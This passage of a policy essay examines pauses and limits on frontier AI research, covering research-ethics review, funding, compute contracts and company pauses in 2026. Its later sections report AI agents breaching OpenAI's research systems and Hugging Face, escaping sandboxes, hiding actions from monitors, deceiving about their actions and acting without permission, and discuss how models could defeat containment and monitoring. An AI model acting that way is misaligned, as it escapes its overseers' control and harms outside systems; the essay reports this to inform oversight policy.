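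In his more detailed versions, Bostrom favours moving quickly until superintelligence is ready, then pausing for some months or a few years before full use. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers can study the real system. He also replaces the fixed date with a policy that depends on tests, which is better than any delay set in advance. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

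All of this counts only the interests of people already alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he emphasised that it leaves out other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

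Bostrom's own argument supports limits on some research. He wants a pause when the most capable system exists but is not yet in full use, which is when internal testing would be most intense. His argument gives much less support to delaying an ordinary frontier model now.

### The case for going ahead

Critics of limits, and often safety researchers too, say that people cannot study the side effects of a system nobody has built. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about a debate among people worried about AI, reports that alignment research works better with more advanced models. Participants could not agree on when to pause or for how long. Many had signed an open letter that year asking for a simple six-month halt, but the organisers could not find anyone to argue for one.

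Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, also consider the 2023 letter premature in hindsight. More powerful models had not caused significant harm by then, and people had learned a great deal from scaling. The attack on Hugging Face followed a month later, but it does little to vindicate the letter, because the six-month halt it proposed would have ended almost three years earlier.

The best reply is that developers can learn from small steps. In the earlier example, suppose the developer first builds a version a tenth of the size. This version gains 1 if it is safe, loses 20 if it is dangerous, and always reveals which it is. If it is safe, the developer builds the rest later and gains another 8.1. This plan is worth about 8.5 on average, compared with 5.8 for building everything now. Waiting without building is better only if it has more than a 92% chance of revealing whether the project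 is safe.

However, small steps help only if they limit the possible harm and reveal the danger. If the small version could cause the full loss of 200, the plan would be worth about 4.9, less than building everything at once. A test of one agent would not have shown what OpenAI's agents could do by pooling their discoveries. The argument from knowledge is therefore a good reason to allow gradual research under containment, but not a large jump in capability.

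Delay also leads to deaths and slows growth. If more capable AI would lead to better medicines, delaying it means that some patients will die who could have lived, and their deaths are as irreversible as any harm from AI. A regulator can easily overlook these patients, because nobody knows whom an undiscovered drug would have saved. Alexander argues that regulators tend to err toward delay. For example, the US drug regulator keeps medicines fairly safe, but its long delays also lead to deaths.

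Supporters of limits can accept all of this and still defend a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 10 million people die in 60 days, or roughly an eighth of 1% of the world's population. Even on the very generous assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths the moment it arrived, a 60-day delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. A ten-year delay would need a much larger reduction. Limits on frontier training also leave people free to use existing models and specialised medical systems, so much of the benefit would continue.

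Another objection is that progress may jump when a pause ends. Chips get better and researchers find more efficient methods even while large training runs are paused. When the pause ends, developers can use all these improvements at once, which people in the field call an "overhang". Alexander considers this worse than gradual progress, which lets developers find and fix problems in a series of slightly stronger models. Bostrom adds that the world would have had less time to adapt to weaker systems.

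The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. If the computing power available for a training run triples every year, a two-year pause would allow a ninefold increase in one step, but a six-week pause would allow only about 14%. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves in 2026 lasted only weeks, so this objection hardly applies to them.

Regulators should control how a longer pause ends. They could raise the ceiling in stages, as Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, so that developers would have to test intermediate models before building the largest one. A long pause might also reduce the jump by making it less profitable to buy chips. But a staged return would be difficult to enforce, because developers would hold a large stock of unused computing power and have a strong incentive to push for a faster return.

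Pauses can go wrong in other ways. Bostrom warns that an early pause could look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. A national security exemption could move the work into military programmes, where outsiders see less of it. A temporary halt could also become permanent because ending it never feels comfortable. He considers these problems less serious when a leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government could reduce the risk of a permanent halt by setting an end date, as the biologists behind the 1974 halt effectively did.

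Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question the need for drastic limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect the largest effects to take decades, which would leave time to adapt.

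Their evidence comes mainly from how people use AI. Hospitals, courts and other institutions have been slow to adopt complex models for important decisions, partly because failures appear only in practice. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was of little use.

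Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI's effects and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Better computer security, for instance, protects people against any attacker, whether a criminal, a foreign government or a runaway agent, even if a developer ignores the rules or hides what it is doing. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic limits meant to prevent a loss of control would make matters worse, for example by concentrating power in the few organisations allowed to build it.

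Slow adoption is much less reassuring about research itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, and they could do harm without any hospital or court adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before that attack, and their argument applies better to products than to accidents during training and testing. Resilience is still useful against such accidents, since Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own defences before OpenAI did.

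Resilience also does little against harm from which nobody can recover, and defences take time to build. If a developer discovers that a model can break into a hospital's computer systems and releases the model a few weeks later, the hospital will not have time to replace them. Delaying the release could give defenders that time, especially if the developer first let them use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses. A ban on building the model would protect them from it, but they would lose its help and would still be exposed if someone else built a similar one.

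## What can funders, universities and conferences require?

A funder can refuse to pay for a project before it starts, and a conference can refuse to publish the results. The NIH has governed much of American biology research through the conditions on its grants. Since 2020, some universities and conferences have tried to use similar powers over AI research, mostly by requiring researchers to describe what could go wrong.

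### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American universities already have review boards to protect people who take part in studies. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* explains. A team that trains an algorithm on public data may therefore not need ethical approval, however people might later use the algorithm.

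Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill this gap. The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) agreed to release no grant money until a project had completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process:

1. Applicants submit a short statement of the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how their design will reduce them.
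2. HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel, drawn from fields as different as computer science and anthropology, comment on each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel clears the project or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and HAI takes the final decision.

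In its first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked the teams on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported all 41. One team was building AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The researchers committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present. Another team wanted to detect stress at work, and an employer could use that technology to monitor staff. Those researchers promised to explain their privacy protections in every paper, but a company could still copy the technology and leave the protections out.

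Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their design. With so few replies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, though some only if they had to. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change, and one team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Another researcher said the panel's concerns had come too late because the team had already collected its data.

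The review also made people think about misuse before the panel had said anything. An engineer described spending two hours thinking up bad uses of the team's technology, to avoid the embarrassment of missing an obvious one. Several participants wanted more guidance. A medical researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped with the hardest part of the problem, deciding whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

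This is fairly weak evidence that the ESR changes research. The participants judged their own projects, some had applied to HAI because they liked the idea of the review, and nobody compared them with similar teams that had no review.

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team, designing an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, realised that someone could use it to find poisons. The researchers consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the ESR, which began work on a framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The problem resembles the worry about frontier models, and a review at the funding stage caught it early.

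### Impact statements and ethics flags

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society. It replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS also adopted ethics guidelines that year, under which it accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one. The statements got authors to write about harm, but earlier studies found that they did so unevenly and struggled to put ethical principles into practice.

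Nishi and colleagues studied whether ethics review changes the research itself. They chose ICLR, another leading conference, because it publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. ICLR reviewers can flag papers for ethical concerns, and the number flagged rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The researchers found 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere. The authors had changed nothing related to the concern in 217 of them, and had mainly changed the wording in another 153. Only 76, or 17%, had different methods or procedures, such as a new safety evaluation or tighter control of data.

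Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected. One interviewee described peer review as "really about an editorial process". But the study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. It also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, and the conference had more influence over those. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and some of those reviewers may have been wrong.

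One problem with conference review is that it usually happens after the authors have built the system and run most of the experiments. Nishi and colleagues suggest an earlier ethics submission, while the design can still change. They also want authors to confidentially disclose previous ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Both ideas would make it harder for authors to wait for a more lenient reviewer, but neither would affect a company that doesn't need to publish.

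*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes an "X-Risk Sheet" for researchers to analyse how a paper might affect existential risks, those that could permanently limit humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve the balance between safety and general capability, which would help to identify work that is safety research mostly in name. They don't expect researchers to link a paper directly to a particular accident, because accidents in complex systems have many causes, including competition and a poor safety culture. This is realistic, but it makes a claimed benefit hard to check. The sheet is voluntary and meant for safety papers, so it does little about researchers whose only aim is a more capable model.

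### Conditions on public grants

In 2022, the US Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of basic research, to make applicants address ethical and societal issues where they apply. The law gave the agency two years to do this (PolicyRisk, *Research ethics*). When the two years ended in August 2024, NSF was still asking the public how to implement the requirement (Seger 2024, *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act*).

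The law is mild. Applicants can describe any "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society", or state that none are apparent, and NSF decides how much weight to give the answer. An applicant could comply fully without mentioning side effects that nobody can yet foresee or measure.

NSF does set firm conditions on other matters. Its current grant rules deny money to any university that has a contract with a Confucius Institute, a Chinese-backed centre for language and culture, unless the director grants a waiver. In July 2026, the agency proposed rules that would tighten research security, adopt the government's category of dangerous gain-of-function research and let NSF end a grant when its priorities change (Cobb, 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*). NSF could presumably set a firm limit on AI research too, if someone could define the dangerous work better than officials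 first did in biology.

European funders have also relied mainly on asking applicants questions. The 2021 paper *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* examined NSF, the EU's Horizon 2020 programme and the main British public funder, UK Research and Innovation. It found that the funders' wording stressed public benefit, which gave applicants little reason to volunteer the risks. Horizon Europe, which replaced Horizon 2020, now makes applicants complete an ethics self-assessment with questions about AI, and the EU can write ethics requirements into the grant agreement. The UK's public funder for engineering expects researchers to anticipate and reflect on the consequences of their work. These conditions concern how a team handles its risks and don't limit the level of capability a project may reach.

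### Paying for knowledge of side effects first

Funders can also control the order of the work. A funder could pay for a study of an existing system's side effects and release money for a more capable system only after seeing the results. Researchers would then have funding to investigate during the delay.

A funder can put more money into studying harm without withholding money from other research. The 2022 law requires NSF to support research on the societal risks of the work it funds and on ways to reduce them. Charities do much the same by choosing which topics to fund. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical research on AI safety. In the UK, AISI and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that year. Grants like these are easier to agree on than a ban because they don't require anyone to stop their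 research.

But outside researchers can't study an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, and research budgets have to grow very fast to keep up with developers' spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier. A fund that stayed the same size would have shrunk by four-fifths relative to that spending.

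A rule could instead require developers to spend a fixed share of their spending on studying side effects. At 5%, Anthropic would have had to spend about $300 million of its $5.9 billion for those six months. It has promised $200 million to study AI's effects on the economy and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At the rate it spent the $5.9 billion, $200 million would last about six days. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the $5.9 billion will also have paid for safety research. A public funder can't impose this rule on a company it doesn't fund.

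### Who pays for the frontier?

All the grants that the ESR had reviewed by late 2024 would together have paid for about two days of Anthropic's training, research and internal use in early 2026. The company funds this work with sales and investors' money. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

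On November 19, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq after the largest initial public offering on record. The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic lists computing, infrastructure and staff among its uses for the money.

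Investors on this scale could, in theory, set safety conditions as a grant-maker does. The seven companies are unlikely to ask for a slower pace, because several of them sell chips or cloud services to Anthropic and would profit from its growth. Their shares also generally carry no votes. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force the company to pause or easily stop it from pausing. They can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

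### How computing contracts make a pause more expensive

Anthropic has promised to buy computing power years in advance. The published totals differ because they count different things, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the first two below are not interchangeable.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | A confidential draft of the prospectus, reported in September | Spending with six partners over a decade |
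| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's estimate in October | Firm commitments and possible spending together |
| $900.9 billion | The public filing | Long-term purchases and leases, about half of it due through 2030 |

CNA reports in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* that about 80% of the $518 billion is non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic uses the computing power. The contract with Google, for example, requires at least $111.1 billion by July 2033, and Anthropic must make up any shortfall.

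Suppose a developer rents chips for $8 billion a year to build its next model, and a one-year pause would cost it $10 billion in lost sales. If it can cancel the rental, it saves $8 billion, so the pause costs only $2 billion. If it can't cancel, the pause costs the full $10 billion. The developer can recover part of this by using the chips for something else, such as serving customers of its existing models. If that brings in $5 billion, the pause costs $5 billion.

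Anthropic should be able to do this for a while, since it reports more demand than its computing power can serve. It can also give the chips to safety researchers, though their work brings in no revenue. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its delay in pretraining only 11 days after the listing, and that smaller research projects continued. The contracts evidently didn't rule out a short delay.

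A long pause by one company would be much harder. If half of the $900.9 billion falls due over roughly four years, the payments average about $110 billion a year. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and expected nearly $105 billion more from the November share sales. Together, these would cover about two years of payments with no revenue. Revenue wouldn't vanish at once, but customers would start to leave for better models if competitors didn't pause too.

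If every developer paused, customers would have fewer reasons to switch, so the same contracts would be easier to pay for. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to prefer limits that bind the whole industry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, interprets the filing to mean that, apart from allowing embedded evaluators, the company would slow down only if others did too. Anthropic's delay in November went slightly further than he expected.

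Contracts can allow for a pause. Anthropic's deals with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion according to the draft prospectus, can largely be cancelled with 90 days' notice. But a six-week delay would end before the notice expired, so cancelling would save no money during it. A better clause would suspend payments whenever a regulator ordered a halt. The supplier would then bear some of the cost and would probably charge more from the start.

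### Should share offerings wait for a law?

Before Anthropic went public, an opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, argued that Congress should halt share offerings by frontier developers until it passed a law on AI safety. Developers would then need a federal licence to sell shares to the public. The licence would require independent evaluation, insurance and an authority that could pause training regardless of any computing contract. Companies that are already public, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, would also need a licence for their frontier work.

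This has precedents. Congress has required railways and electric utilities to get official approval before issuing securities, and when it opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it required them to have a federal licence. But under existing law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, can delay an offering but can't block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

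The article's best argument is that once pension funds and index funds own the company's shares, millions of households will lose money if a law slows the company down, and they may oppose the law. This is the late phase of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology has become hard to control, and a share offering could bring it on quickly.

However, Anthropic had signed most of its large computing contracts and raised $141 billion before it sold any shares to the public. Delaying the listing would have left those contracts and that money in place. It would also have given an advantage to Alphabet and Microsoft, which can pay for AI out of other businesses, until the licence applied to them too. And much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's spending comes from the documents it had to publish to list.

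Most of this proposal's effect would come from the licence, which Congress could require for training frontier models without delaying a share sale. The article also suggests a smaller step that needs no new law. The SEC could decline to speed up an offering until the company discloses whether its computing contracts allow a safety pause without penalty. It is too late to ask this of Anthropic before its listing, but OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

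## What limits have AI companies put on their own research?

OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their research in the second half of 2026. Each halt covered particular models or kinds of training, and other research continued.

| Company and dates | What stopped | What continued | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July 20 | Work in which frontier models could run code or use the internet on research computers | Each project that met new security rules | The attack on Hugging Face |
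| OpenAI, two weeks in the summer | RL on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, tests and customer products | To secure research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | The largest planned RL run | Smaller runs and tests | To gather more evidence that its models were aligned |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests in which agents tried to break out | An agent in training had got online |
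| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects | To improve security and alignment |

### OpenAI's pauses

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service in which models run code during training. It soon restored a more restricted version and then decided project by project what could resume. The two-week RL pause fell within this period. OpenAI stressed that it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". In an interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave another reason for slowing down, saying the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

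OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring. It said in August that the new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A serious breach could therefore continue for about an hour. If California's account of the September incident is right, the run continued for two hours after OpenAI had detected the problem. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

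The restrictions slowed work on Astra far more than they slowed OpenAI's research as a whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the company tightened security for Astra on August 7. The chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Moving to weaker models may well have reduced the risk, but a developer limited on one model can still make progress with another. Anyone who wants to slow capability research in general also has to decide what developers may do with the chips freed by a restriction, a question OpenAI raises.

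By the start of September, OpenAI had restarted its largest run but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. A wider pause began on September 20 and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI reported the restart three weeks later, on October 23.

During the pause, teams of agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems. They escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. They also led OpenAI to a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training with internet access blocked. Under the economic models of waiting, the pause was worthwhile because the tests changed what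 the company did next. But the tests also showed how many weaknesses remained after OpenAI had spent much of the summer strengthening its research systems.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that the model was more deceptive about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more RL, so the cancellation did not end the underlying research.

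### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) for several weeks. It had also halted external tests of its models' hacking ability, the kind in which its three incidents occurred.

Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the later delay in pretraining, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said the delay had freed staff to work on security and monitoring, and that the company had found and repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. That number doesn't show how many were serious. Anthropic also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the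 general release of new ones. The release pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that is mostly hostile to Anthropic.

Anthropic requires a 14-day wait before any newly trained model that advances the frontier may help build its successors. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

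At the current pace of development, the wait probably delays Anthropic's research very little. Its researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it. If the new model would speed up research by 20%, waiting 14 days for it sets the work back by less than three days.

The wait would matter much more if models could design and train their own successors within days. Waiting 14 days between generations would allow at most 26 a year, while waiting 90 days, the top of the range Amodei wants Congress to require, would allow about four. According to Business Standard, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were already getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping to develop them.

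The exemption for safety work lets people study a model before it helps to build the next one, but it is the easiest part of the rule to interpret too broadly. OpenAI, for instance, counts improving its reward models, which score a model's behaviour during RL, among its alignment techniques, but a better reward model could also help to train a more capable system. Because the wait is Anthropic's own experiment, the company decides what counts as safety work and which new models advance the frontier.

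### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards for more capable models, and the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic had already loosened the policy once. In the 2023 version, it promised that before training any model that needed the third level of safeguards, it would define the fourth, including tests to warn when a model was close to needing it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, its policy had broad capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic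 replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. The two decisions are consistent because Anthropic was in a position to delay. In late September, Mowshowitz judged that it had a clear edge among the most capable models. Promising to pause only while ahead reduces the danger that a less careful developer will take the lead during a pause. But such a promise gives the least protection in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

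### A safety case for training

On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for RL training that rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Ideally, a developer's documents for each run would amount to a safety case. The overall claim would be that this run, in this computing environment, is acceptably unlikely to cause serious harm. Each of the three parts would support that claim differently:

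| Part | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The model seldom attempts harmful or unauthorised actions | Reviews of training data and scoring, alignment tests, worst-case stress tests | The model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, or training rewards cheating |
| Containment | An attempt would not reach outside systems | Repeated break-out attempts using versions of the model from the training run | Someone finds a new escape route, or the model outgrows the version that tested the barriers |
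| Monitoring | Staff or software would stop an escape before it did serious harm | Tests of how many bad actions the monitors catch, tamper-proof records, automatic pauses | The model hides its reasoning, or staff dismiss a correct alert |

OpenAI had already run tests that could supply such evidence. It turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into "honeypots", tempting targets that show whether a model will attack the systems around it instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging about Astra if it did not recognise the tests, but it is weak evidence about later models, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests within weeks. A developer would therefore need fresh evidence for every run, and probably at several points during it, because training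 keeps changing the model.

The argument is strongest if the three protections fail independently. If each had a 10% chance of failing against a dangerous model, all three would then fail only 0.1% of the time. But a model good enough to recognise a test may also be better at escaping and at hiding its reasoning. If the same cause made all three fail, the chance of that happening would be close to 10%.

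OpenAI's guidelines also require the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve a run, and staff to record their dissents by imagining beforehand how it might go wrong. The developer must also be able to pause the run or return to an earlier version of the model. Mowshowitz would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the people who can refuse a run. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would have drawn more attention to the early signs in May.

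Mowshowitz quotes a more basic objection from Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes that training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would allow a run only if the developer could guarantee that it would not interfere with other people's systems. A safety case can support either standard, because "acceptably safe" depends on who has to accept the risk. The three people who approve an OpenAI run all work for OpenAI, while Hugging Face and the Australian government had no say in the runs that affected them.

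In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before people outside the company get access. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees some of these decisions.

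Specialists in safety engineering doubt that AI developers have borrowed much more than the form of the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare AI safety cases with the established kind, which the British nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965. Engineers begin an established safety case when they begin the design, and revise it until the system is retired. Papers on AI have mostly argued that an existing model is safe to deploy because tests have not found dangerous behaviour. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and firing birds at the engines is only one of many checks.

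Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in how AI researchers build the arguments in safety cases. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence with no reasoning to connect the two. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document serves only to rubber-stamp a decision. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July attack, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

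Feakins and colleagues criticize earlier work, including the 2024 paper by Buhl and colleagues, and OpenAI's guidelines address part of that criticism. The guidelines apply while a developer is still making the model and include choices about training data and scoring, but they cover only reinforcement learning (RL). Feakins and colleagues object to writing separate cases for separate stages, because the risks at one stage depend on decisions at another. For example, what a model learns in pretraining affects what RL can bring out and how strong the containment has to be. OpenAI's stage-by-stage reviews would meet this objection only if each review could reopen earlier decisions.

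A complete case could also easily run to hundreds of pages, according to Anthropic, which published some outlines in 2024. Ideally, the case would put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Developers cannot yet calculate such a limit reliably, so much of the decision would still depend on judgment.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Outsiders with good access could check whether a safety case is more than paperwork. In September, Anthropic promised embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI agreed to match it. An earlier pilot at OpenAI offered far less access.

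METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two evaluators could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI computers that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose what it had removed.

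Even with this limited access, the evaluators found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, one of which agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. A safety case that relied on the monitoring would have had a serious gap. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Access has since widened, but less than the companies promised. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and the next month METR published its findings on the pace of development. Mowshowitz welcomes what both companies have done but concludes that neither has given evaluators as much access as an employee has, largely because the companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival.

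It is reasonable for companies to worry about theft, but a right to remove sensitive information can also protect them from embarrassment. Companies could at least let evaluators report that something was removed and what kind of information it was. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

### Marketing and lost ground

Some critics think this restraint is mostly in the companies' own interest. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post from June, calls it "pretty convenient" for Anthropic if competitors pause while it has billions of dollars coming in. After Amodei's November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that regulation suited to companies that can afford large legal teams would let established developers write the rules and shut others out.

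Restraint brings Anthropic some benefits. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies copy it. Anthropic's shares were up about 10% on the day he announced the delay and the 14-day wait, although other news may have contributed. These benefits don't show that the caution is fake, because a practice can attract staff and investors and still reduce risk. Marketing is also a poor explanation for spending a fifth more computing power on monitored work, or for cancelling a model weeks before its planned release.

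Rivals kept releasing models during the pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases are a poor measure of how much the pauses set companies back, because the rivals had probably trained the models earlier and would have released them anyway. Most of the setback from Anthropic's delay will come in 2027, when its next model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

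OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it cites as a reason for common standards. On November 30, it proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

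OpenAI suggested comparing models by combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, so a threshold could apply before anyone has tested the finished model. But perplexity is an indirect guide to what a model can do, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to attack computers.

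Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI expects to restrict its research much further on its own. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has argued a general pause would hold only if the leading developers took part. An OpenAI essay promises to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but adds that broader interventions are required. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

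In September, Mowshowitz suggested a quicker, less formal approach in which Anthropic would hold back its largest new models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. He advised the company not to announce this or commit to it, because coordination between competitors carries legal risk. But without an announcement, rivals cannot rely on the restraint and outsiders cannot tell it apart from an ordinary delay.

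## What does the law require before release, and could stricter limits be enforced?

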